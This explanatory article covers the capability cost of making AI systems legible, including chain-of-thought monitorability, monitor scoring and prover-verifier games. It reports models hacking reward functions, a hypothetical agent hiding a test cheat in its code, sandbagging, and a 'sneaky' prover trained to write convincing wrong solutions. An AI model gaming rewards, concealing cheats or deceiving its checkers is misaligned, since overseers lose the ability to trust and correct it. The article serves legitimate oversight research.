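# How much capability AI systems lose when they are required to be legible

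## What legibility means and how its cost is measured

Legibility, in AI research, is how easily a person or a weaker system can understand and check what an AI system produces or does. It matters because AI systems now do work that their users cannot easily redo, and users who cannot follow a result have to trust it without checking. But a model that has to convince a weaker checker may solve fewer problems than one that only has to be right, and a network with readable parts may need more computing power to reach the same quality. The *legibility tax* is the performance a system loses when its developers train it for legibility instead of for performance alone. Published estimates range from large losses to small gains, partly because the studies make different things legible and measure the loss in different units.

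### Language models and their written reasoning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and track its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers.

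Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be a short program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code. This kind of reward does not depend on whether a person could follow the model's work.

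A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text can carry real information about how the model got there. Information inside a transformer moves only from lower layers to upper ones, so the model can feed a late layer's result into an early layer only by writing a token and reading it again. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which works as the model's scratch memory. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from the propensity to do so, which is a model's tendency to write out steps it could have done internally. Changes in training could remove the propensity. The necessity is harder to remove, but it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The text may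 still omit the part an overseer is looking for, and in principle the tokens could come to mean something other than what they mean in English.

### Answers, reasoning and internals

Researchers use "legible" to describe an answer and its justification, the written reasoning that came before the answer, or the computation inside the network. Any one of these can be legible when the other two are not.

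An answer can be legible even when the process that produced it is hidden. If a system gives the factors of 8,051 as "83 × 97", anyone can confirm this with one multiplication, without knowing how the system found them. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses legibility in this sense. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, judges them. The paper calls a solution checkable when the verifier accepts the prover's correct work (completeness) and rejects incorrect work, including work that an adversary wrote to fool it (soundness). It distinguishes this from explainability, which tries to recover how the model actually reasoned, whether or not it reasoned correctly. Correctness does not ensure legibility. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers to grade-school mathematics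 problems, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, while the final answers stayed correct.

An AI system's written reasoning can be legible even when its product and weights are not. For example, a programming agent might write in its chain of thought that it will cheat the tests, then submit several thousand lines of code in which the cheat is hard to find. The cheat is obvious from the reasoning, but a reviewer who sees only the code may never find it. Korbak and colleagues cite similar real cases, in which models exploited flaws in their reward functions and revealed it in their reasoning with phrases such as "Let's hack".

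*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides readable reasoning into two parts and scores each from 0 to 4. The *legibility* score measures whether a person can follow the text, and the *coverage* score measures whether the text contains all the steps the person would need to reach the same output. A complete derivation in a language the user cannot read gets full marks for coverage and none for legibility. To test the language model that assigns the scores, Emmons and colleagues deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and deleting paragraphs lowered coverage, often without changing legibility. A claim that a training method "preserved readable reasoning" could therefore rest on either score.

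A system's internal computation can be legible even if the system doesn't justify its outputs. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes language models of 125 million parameters whose internal units act as readable detectors. These models still output only probabilities for the next token, so a person can read which units fired but has no argument to check. The paper also reports that when training pushed too hard for crisp units, some collapsed into "dead constants", which were perfectly crisp but uninformative because they always gave the same output. Adding a term to the training objective that forced each unit's output to vary fixed this. On any measure of legibility, a high score can be meaningless in this way, and the capability lost in reaching a meaningless score is poor evidence of how much would be lost in reaching a useful one.

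Readable internals also come in degrees. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes variable transparency, the ability to understand snapshots of a model's intermediate state, from algorithmic transparency, the ability to use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, starts from a block of random tokens and refines the whole block over repeated passes instead of writing left to right. Between passes, it carries forward vectors of numbers that nobody can read directly. The paper calculates an upper bound on the longest run of sequential computation without a readable intermediate state. This bound is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size if the vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

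To find out which figure applies, they kept only the tokens in the vectors that the model rated above 3% probability. Benchmark scores in coding, mathematics and science matched those of the unmodified model, and most of the remaining tokens were guesses at words in the final text, at or near that position. So the snapshots became readable with no measured loss of capability. Algorithmic transparency remained harder, because every token in the block can change at every pass.

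### Scoring how well a monitor reads a model

A monitor is a model or person that reads a system's reasoning or actions to detect some property of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The property may be misconduct, such as deception, or something harmless, such as whether the agent used a particular hint. OpenAI built 13 evaluations around this definition. Some change the agent's situation and test whether the monitor can tell why the agent's behaviour changed. Others test whether the monitor can identify which of a few possible solution routes the agent took, or predict a measurable fact about the output.

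Monitorability is a weaker requirement than *faithfulness*, which means that the written reasoning matches the internal computation. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that skips writing "2×2=4" in the middle of a long multiplication. The text is an incomplete record of the computation, but a monitor that knows the same fact loses no information. They name two ways monitoring can fail: the text can omit relevant information, or include it in a form the monitor cannot understand.

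Researchers disagree about whether monitorability is a property of the model alone. OpenAI treats it as a joint property of the agent and the monitor, since a better monitor extracts more from the same text. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) uses the term for an intrinsic property of the model. Either way, every measurement is made with a particular monitor, so comparing two models requires using the same monitor for both.

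The usual score is g-mean². It multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

G-mean² is a monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. A monitor with rates of 90% and 95% scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The product is low for monitors that don't distinguish between the two kinds of case. If only 1% of cases involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its true positive rate is zero and so is its g-mean². A monitor that flags at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

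The score doesn't account for how rare the property is. In 10,000 cases of which 100 involve cheating, the 0.855 monitor catches 90 of the 100 and raises 495 false alarms, so about 15% of its flags are correct. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful where the model can easily try again.

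Tests that plant a cue, such as a hint at a certain answer, need a more elaborate score, which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out in full. When the model gives the hinted answer, a single response can't show whether the hint caused it or the model would have chosen it anyway, so the calculation uses rates. If the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 70% of the time with it, the hint added 50 points. It therefore accounts for at least 0.50/0.70, or 71%, of the hinted answers, and a useful monitor should attribute at least that share of them to the hint. The score compares the monitor's true positive rate with this minimum. Its true negative rate is the geometric mean of two rates, one from responses without the hint and one from responses where the hint was present but the model did not follow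 it, so a monitor that avoids false positives only when there is no hint cannot score well.

These estimates are unreliable when the cue has little effect. Guan and colleagues found that an apparent fall in monitorability late in one of OpenAI's training runs was an artefact. The test measured sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, but by then the model had almost stopped doing it, so the score reflected chance differences between small samples. To avoid this, they use 60% of the responses to decide whether the cue had a real effect and the other 40% to compute the score. They report no result when fewer than 10% of the test problems qualify. Xiong and colleagues used a different cut-off, keeping only cases in which the hint changed at least 5% of outputs, so g-mean² values from different studies are not directly comparable.

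The scores also become outdated quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI described most frontier reasoning models as fairly monitorable. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that monitorability had decreased substantially compared with previous models, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Stating the cost

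The idea of a tax on safe systems is older than the work on legibility. The EA Forum entry on the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making an AI system aligned with human intentions, lists uses or forerunners of the term by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, Paul Christiano in 2020 and Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021. Jan Leike, whom Kirchner and colleagues cite for their "legibility tax", divided it into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A *performance tax* is a drop in what the aligned model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the researchers' time, computing and human feedback that alignment work uses. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a raw model and one fit for release. Leike illustrates this delay with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its alignment training took about nine months the first time and about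 three by the time of his post, because OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

Most of the experiments on legibility measure some form of performance tax. They state it in one of three ways.

One way to measure the cost of legibility is to train two systems on the same data for the same number of steps, one with the legibility requirement and one without, and compare their accuracy. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* uses this design, with a conventional model that has the same size, data, optimizer and schedule as the readable ones. Kirchner and colleagues also used it to measure the gap between a prover trained for checkability and one trained for correctness. The method needs only two training runs. But the same number of steps doesn't always take the same amount of computation, since a legibility method may also have to train a verifier or make extra passes. A new design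 may also look worse than it is, because developers have spent years tuning the settings of conventional networks.

The **compute multiplier at equal performance** is how many times more training computation the legible system needs to match the unconstrained one. On a plot of performance against compute for both systems, the accuracy gap is the vertical distance between the curves and the multiplier is the horizontal distance. Measuring the multiplier takes several training runs at different sizes, but the result does not depend on a benchmark's units, and a developer can convert it into money or time.

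Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the percentage of extra inference compute (the compute used to run a finished model) that an aligned model needs to match the baseline. If the model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match it, the tax is 100%. Leike gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, which is right if the four answers come on top of a first attempt. If the first attempt is one of the four, the tax is 30%. OpenAI's "monitorability tax" is mainly the extra inference compute needed when a smaller model that reasons for longer replaces a larger one.

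The developer pays a multiplier on training costs once per model, but a multiplier on inference costs applies to every use. How much either matters depends on who is paying. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a rival. For AI systems that do safety research, he thought a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable. If the research for a new model would otherwise cost 1% of that model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% raises this to 11%, which is expensive but still affordable. He added that the next model must not carry a much higher performance tax than the present one, or the taxes would compound from generation to generation.

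### Why the cost can be negative

Requiring legibility restricts a network's weights to settings that satisfy some condition, such as having few connections or producing text that a verifier accepts. The best of these settings cannot outperform the best setting overall, because the overall search already includes them. Likewise, when a legibility term is added to the training objective, the system that maximizes the combined objective cannot score higher on performance than the system that maximizes performance alone. The capability lost to legibility is therefore zero or positive when measured on the training objective and at the optimum.

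Actual training does not reach the optimum, and the training objective matters little for its own sake. When data is limited, a model can do better on that objective and worse on new data. For example, if ten points lie roughly along a straight line, with some noise, a ninth-degree polynomial can pass through all ten exactly, but a line will usually predict an eleventh point better because the polynomial has fitted the noise. A legibility requirement can help in the same way if it happens to rule out solutions that only memorize.

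Limited search is another reason a restricted system can outperform an unrestricted one. Training changes the weights in small steps from a starting point and stops when the budget runs out. A restriction may remove dead ends or keep the search near solutions that are easy to improve. The restricted system may then perform better when training stops, even though a better unrestricted solution exists.

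The test may also reward something the original objective did not. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raised scores on standard benchmarks, a negative tax. His most striking example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original was trained to predict web text rather than to help users.

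Asking a model to write out its steps improves its results and puts more of its computation into words, but the extra text is also extra computation. Chain of thought therefore doesn't prove, as is often claimed, that legibility and capability go together. The fair comparison is with a system that uses the same amount of computation without having to write readably. Legibility and capability also don't reliably rise together in training. Xiong and colleagues trained two small reasoning models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science or instruction-following problems and tracked task performance and monitorability for 800 steps. Performance rose in most of the runs, while monitorability usually jumped within the first 300 steps and then stalled or slipped. The correlation between the two was positive in some domains and negative in others. For one of the models, training on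 science problems slightly lowered monitorability on science itself. The amount of capability lost for a given gain in legibility is therefore not fixed, and a loss measured for one training recipe may not apply to another.

### What it means for the cost to grow with scale

The loss of a language model tends to fall smoothly as training compute increases, and researchers often describe the fall with a power law. Suppose that with C operations of training compute the unconstrained system reaches a loss of C^(−α), in suitable units, and the legible one reaches b·C^(−β). The exponents α and β say how fast each improves, and b is a constant offset. To match an unconstrained system trained with C operations, the legible system needs some larger amount C′ such that

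b·C′^(−β) = C^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute multiplier:

k = b^(1/β) · C^(α/β − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale, though it can still be large. With both exponents at 0.050, loss falls so slowly with compute that a legible system whose loss is always 5% higher needs about 2.7 times the compute to catch up. The absolute gap in loss still shrinks as both losses fall, so the same data could support both a report that the gap is closing and a report that the compute multiplier is constant.

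If the legible system improves more slowly, the multiplier grows without limit as compute increases. With illustrative values of α = 0.050 and β = 0.045, α/β − 1 is about 0.111, and the multiplier grows about 3.6-fold between 10^20 and 10^25 operations. A legible system that needed twice the compute at the lower end would need about 7.2 times as much at the upper end. If β were larger than α, the multiplier would shrink, and at some scale the legible system would outperform the other.

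Differences this small are hard to see in an experiment. Over a hundredfold range of compute, which is wide for an academic study, these two exponents change the ratio between the losses by only about 2.3%. Variation between training runs could easily hide that, and many studies have only one run per design, including the 125-million-parameter comparison above and OpenAI's series of models of different sizes. The formula also does not cover a worse case, in which the legible system's loss levels off at a floor that the unconstrained system's loss goes below, and no finite multiplier closes the gap.

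A multiplier converts into a delay. If a developer's training compute grows g-fold each year, it reaches k times today's amount after t years, where g^t = k, so

t = ln k / ln g

The table applies this to the multipliers above and to a hundredfold multiplier, using two assumed growth rates. All of these numbers, like the exponents, are illustrative.

| Compute multiplier k | Delay if compute grows 5-fold a year | Delay if compute doubles each year |
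|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 5 months | 1 year |
| 7.2 | about 1.2 years | about 2.8 years |
| 100 | about 2.9 years | about 6.6 years |

When compute grows quickly, even a large compute multiplier translates into a short delay. If that growth slowed, the same multiplier would mean a longer delay. This conversion covers only training, so a legible system that is also more expensive to run remains more expensive after it has caught up.

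Percentage points on a benchmark are the riskiest unit for judging a trend, because scores have a ceiling. If an unconstrained model scores 50% and its legible counterpart 40%, while much larger versions score 99% and 97%, the gap falls from ten points to two. But the small legible model makes 1.2 times as many errors as its unconstrained counterpart, and the large one makes three times as many. The scores that Emmons and colleagues report for written reasoning are also close to the ceiling. Their five models range from 95.3% to 99.4% on coverage, a spread of about four points, but the lowest-scoring model falls short of a perfect score by nearly eight times as much as the highest. Gaps also shrink at the bottom of the scale, where two models that can hardly do a task at all will both score near zero. On a hard benchmark, a constant compute multiplier can therefore produce a gap in points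 that is negligible for small models, widens for mid-sized ones and closes again for the largest.

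## Training a strong model to convince a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues first measured the legibility tax in 2024, by training a prover to convince a much smaller verifier. Their method draws on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Many problems, such as factoring 8,051, are harder to solve than to check. Complexity theorists model such cases as an exchange between an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier with much less computing power.

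### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this exchange into a way of training neural networks. A prover network receives a yes-or-no problem and sends a message to a verifier network, which answers the problem after seeing both. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", even when that is wrong. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and works against it when the correct answer is "no". The verifier is complete if some prover can always get it to answer "yes" when "yes" is correct, and sound if no prover can ever get it to answer "yes" when "no" is correct.

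Whether training leads to such a verifier depends on who settles on a strategy first and when the players learn the problem. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game that differ in these two ways. If the verifier knows the problem before it chooses a strategy, it can always give that problem's answer without learning to check anything. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in the prover's messages, so the prover's best strategy is to send uninformative ones. The game works when the verifier commits first, before it knows the problem. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version, where neither player gains by changing strategy, are exactly the complete and sound ways of checking.

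Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images, each containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to identify the colour but could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover for the location. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus. When the plus was the wrong colour, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, stayed at 100%, and was still 99% when they optimized the messages directly. The precision of a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover fell to 0% in both tests. Training against an adversary therefore made the checking reliable.

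This game could not reveal a legibility tax, because the prover never had to solve anything. It argued for "yes" every time.

### Completeness and soundness for written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues gave the prover a harder job. It has to find the answer to a mathematics problem as well as justify it, and the verifier scores the written solution. Let x be a problem and z a solution. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. A prover h is checkable by the verifier v if two conditions hold:

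- **Completeness:** for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover s in the same model family and every problem x, if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

The words "in the same model family" mean that the verifier only has to withstand adversaries of the same size, design and training as the prover it is checking. Real networks do not meet even this standard exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for approximations, in which the prover is usually right and usually believed, and the verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions from a limited set of attacks.

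Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this definition of completeness mixes finding the right answer with justifying it clearly. A model that proves its right answers clearly would still fail the definition if it got some problems wrong. They require only that the verifier accept correct solutions. The difference matters for the tax because Kirchner and colleagues trained a single model to find the right answer and justify it clearly in the same piece of text.

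### A round of training

Each round of training begins by training the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues split the training problems evenly between the verifier and the prover, so the two models never train on the same problem. They sample solutions to the verifier's problems from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, taking equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each source. In the first round, all the solutions come from the starting model.

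The verifier learns from comparisons. For a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, it gives each an unrestricted score V, and the formula

P(the correct solution ranks higher) = σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect))

turns the difference into a probability, where σ is the logistic function. A difference of 2 gives a probability of about 88%. Training raises this probability across many pairs. A small penalty on V² keeps the scores centred on zero, since adding the same number to every score for a problem would otherwise change nothing.

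The prover trains next, while the verifier stays fixed. The prover is a single model with two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky", and the training program picks one at random for each problem. The instructions for the helpful role ask for a detailed and correct explanation. Those for the sneaky role also tell the model to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful solutions for being correct and convincing, and sneaky ones for being incorrect and convincing.

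At the end of the round, the new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, join its training data. Both models then return to their original weights, so only the data carry over to the next round. A trick that worked in one round is therefore likely to fail in the next, and the model in the sneaky role has to find another.

### Why the reward puts convincingness first

The reward that worked best compares each solution with others to the same problem. Let V′ be a solution's verifier score minus the average score of its batch. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1, whether or not the solution is correct. If V′ is above zero, the reward is +V′ when the solution fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful role, incorrect for the sneaky role) and −V′ otherwise.

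Kirchner and colleagues also tried an alternative reward that puts correctness first. It gives the plain verifier score to any solution that suits the role and a fixed −2 to any other. The table shows both rewards for the helpful role, using made-up scores from a batch whose average is zero.

| Verifier score | Main reward if correct | Main reward if incorrect | Alternative if correct | Alternative if incorrect |
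|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −2 |
| +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −2 |
| −0.3 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 | −2 |
| −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |

Under the main reward, a correct solution with a score just below average gets a lower reward than an incorrect one with a score just above it. The main reward still trained better than the alternative, under which the sneaky role quickly learned to give wrong answers but only slowly learned to make them convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles then settled into different styles. Since most correct solutions come from the helpful role and most incorrect ones from the sneaky role, a verifier can score well by recognizing the style, without checking any mathematics.

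They tested this by training a very small classifier to tell the two roles apart. Under the main reward, it was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to guessing throughout the last. Under the alternative reward, the roles were easy to tell apart in every round. This fits their explanation, although they add that they may not have tuned the alternative well.

The main reward may also contribute to the legibility tax. The helpful prover earns nothing extra for a correct solution that does not convince the small verifier. If some problems are hard to solve convincingly, the prover has little reason to learn to solve them.

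### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem that links their game to their definition of checkability. Under certain assumptions, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they form part of a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads. This means that the verifier chooses its strategy knowing that the provers will respond in the best possible way. The theorem assumes that the provers can implement any fixed mapping from problems to solutions. It also assumes that a prover always earns more for a solution that suits its role than for one that doesn't, and that among suitable solutions it earns more for those with higher verifier scores.

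Suppose the pair is complete and sound. The verifier makes no errors, so it cannot improve. The helpful prover already earns the highest possible reward, and the sneaky prover cannot gain by changing its solutions because every wrong solution scores zero, so the players are at an equilibrium. Now suppose instead that the players are at an equilibrium, where the verifier again makes no errors on the solutions it receives. The helpful prover must solve every problem correctly, because otherwise it could earn more by switching from a wrong answer to a right one. The verifier must give no wrong solution a positive score, because otherwise the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution.

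Several of these assumptions fail in practice. A language model samples its solutions from a distribution, and it can implement only some of the possible mappings. The main reward breaks the rule that suitable solutions always earn more, as the table shows. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero error, which a small network may be unable to do. Training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium either. In each round the verifier learns from past provers and does not anticipate the next one, so the procedure aims at an approximate, local equilibrium.

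The theorem also implies no legibility tax at equilibrium, because a complete prover solves every problem and so loses no accuracy by being checkable. Any accuracy lost in the experiments must come from ways real training departs from the theorem.

### Accuracy and human judgement

Kirchner and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with known numerical answers, and added about 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. The prover and verifier were models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family after light training on human-written mathematics. In the main runs, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The baseline was the same prover, trained by reinforcement learning with a program that checked only the final answer.

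To measure legibility to people, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgements. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, without a calculator, scratch paper or feedback. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, and worked for at most four hours to limit learning and fatigue. The results exclude four contractors who did no better than chance, and cover only problems for which the models produced both correct and incorrect solutions.

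Training for correctness alone gave the highest accuracy and the least legible solutions. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate as training continued. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the study, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. The decline was steepest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a user most needs to catch mistakes.

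Length may explain part of this decline. The correctness-only model came to solve each problem in several ways within one answer, and a reader with 45 seconds may not reach the end of a long solution. With five minutes, the contractors might have judged some of these solutions accurately. Extra time would help less with the unintelligible solutions from late in training.

With checkability training, by contrast, the helpful prover solved more problems over successive rounds, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it was substantially more accurate than the starting model, and its solutions were just as legible. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, with half the accuracy gain according to OpenAI's summary.

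Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracies only in graphs, which Kim and Lee read as about 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. By these estimates, the tax is about 20 percentage points, and the checkable model makes about twice as many errors (40% against 20%). If training improved the checkable model's accuracy half as much as the other model's, the starting model's accuracy was about 40%.

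The evidence about the verifier and the sneaky role is more mixed. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to deceive the verifiers from each round, and these provers needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the first round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three types of attack until round 4. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from a batch that was half correct and half incorrect. These results show growing resistance to three known attacks, but they fall well short of establishing soundness against every prover in the family.

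The sneaky solutions also became subtler. In an early round, one high-scoring wrong answer to a simple percentage problem about lemonade included several rambling paragraphs about the seller's motives. OpenAI's summary gives a clearer example, in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 contains the error 5 × 9 = 36. In one from round 3, Shawna is five times as old as Aliya, which makes her 15, and her father's age is then correctly multiplied out as 5 × 15 = 75. The later solution has correct arithmetic but misstates the question, and a hurried reader is less likely to notice that mistake.

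### The size of the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with the same prover and verifiers of different sizes. Training behaved similarly with verifiers pretrained with between one thousandth and about one sixtieth of the prover's compute. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. In one sample, the prover repeatedly introduced "useful notations" and then answered a question about someone's age in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

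Kirchner and colleagues suggest a reason for each failure. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, so the prover can only learn to exploit its mistakes. A verifier that closely resembles the prover makes mistakes the prover can easily predict. But they say both failures could also come from poor training settings, since they tuned an important setting for only one verifier size. The human evidence for poor legibility at equal size comes from a flawed pilot study, though the sample solutions from that run were also degenerate.

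These results concern the gap in capability between the two models. They do not show how the legibility tax changes with scale, because the prover's size was fixed. To measure that, researchers would have to train provers of several sizes and compare how much accuracy each loses, at a fixed level of legibility, relative to a baseline of the same size trained only for correctness. They would also have to decide whether to scale the verifier. If it grows in proportion to the prover, the tax might stay the same, shrink or grow. If it stays fixed while the prover's compute grows tenfold, a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute would have a ten-thousandth, and training broke down at that ratio.

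People are a fixed checker in this sense. If the breakdown at 10⁻⁴ reflects a real limit, training ever larger models against the same small verifier would eventually fail. A developer could try a larger verifier, but its judgements might be a worse guide to what people can follow. Kirchner and colleagues tested too few verifier sizes with human judges to settle this.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the tax

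Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may overstate the loss of capability. They trained the chain of thought itself to be legible, so the model had to work out the answer and present it in the same text. People solving a hard problem usually make rough notes first and write a clean version later. Training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions might reduce or remove the loss. Kim and Lee add that the prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which could be a separate cause of the loss.

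Using one model for both the helpful and sneaky roles may also increase the legibility tax. The helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that training the same weights to give wrong answers caused this. A separate sneaky model would avoid this interference but would require training another large model.

The comparison also depends on when the correctness-only training stops. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped it earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. If an early version had matched the checkable prover in both accuracy and legibility, the verifier would have added nothing. A full comparison would plot legibility against accuracy throughout both kinds of training, but the human tests covered the correctness-only model at just two points.

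The tax could be larger on harder problems, where a model's most effective way to find an answer may be harder for a small verifier to follow. GSM8K problems are easy, and their solutions follow standard patterns that the prover had already seen in human-written form. Its light training on mathematics included some GSM8K training problems. The method also needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that legibility learned on such problems would carry over to others, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

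Some of the supporting evidence comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had at most one minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could account for changes between rounds. This affects the finding that people had more trouble with later sneaky solutions. It also affects a test of a simpler scheme, in which a prover with no assigned role tried only to maximize the verifier's score. That scheme made verifiers somewhat more robust but did not significantly improve human judgements. Given the pilot's flaws, it remains unclear whether the sneaky role is necessary for legibility to people. The main results on the starting model, the correctness-only model and the helpful prover come from the larger study, which does not have this problem.

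### A small reproduction

Kim and Lee reproduced the game with much smaller public models. Their prover was Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and their verifier had 1.5 billion. On 1,024 GSM8K-type test problems, the untrained model scored 9.6%, the model trained for correctness scored 57.0%, and the prover trained for checkability scored 22.3%. Checkability training produced about 27% of the gain from correctness training, compared with about half in the original study.

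This is evidence that a tax exists, but it doesn't establish how large the tax is. Kim and Lee's reinforcement learning algorithm, verifier loss and prompts were different from OpenAI's. They also rescaled the prover's reward and gave the sneaky role the right answer, because training was too slow otherwise. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky role could no longer match the helpful role's verifier score. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, a much narrower gap than in OpenAI's main runs. They ran no tests with people, so nobody knows how much legibility improved in return for the lost accuracy.

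### Harder problems and a partner that takes turns

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to extend their work to harder mathematics and to programming. The nearest test on competition mathematics uses a related method called tandem training. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for language models. A strong "senior" model and a weaker "junior" model write each solution together, and a coin toss decides which one writes each word. Only the senior is trained, using solutions that reach the right answer. If the senior writes something the junior cannot continue, the solution is likely to fail, so training favours text that the junior can work with.

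West and colleagues started with GSM8K and versions of Llama-2-7b. Their senior had learned a special notation for arithmetic that the junior did not use. Within 20 updates of training with the junior, the share of the senior's solutions containing this notation fell from 99% to 0%. Its accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still above the junior's 24%, and then fell further. When West and colleagues trained the senior alone with the same simple algorithm, the notation stayed at 99% and accuracy still fell, from 40% to 34%. They conclude that the algorithm caused the decline. It probably caused much of it, but the senior lost as much accuracy in its first 20 updates with the junior as it did over the whole run alone, so training with the junior may also have lowered accuracy. Changes to the algorithm greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, and the notation still disappeared.

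In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model with 4 billion parameters. The senior and junior began as identical copies, and the baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward. They tested each senior alone and then with the junior, with the two models taking turns to write a step. The score, pass@4, is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right. They also measured how unpredictable each token of the senior's reasoning was to the junior, so a lower number means more predictable text.

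| Training | Alone (pass@4) | With the junior (pass@4) | Share of solo score kept | Junior's surprise per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best version | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary, stopped at step 120 | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty for departing from the junior | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem, step 120 | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

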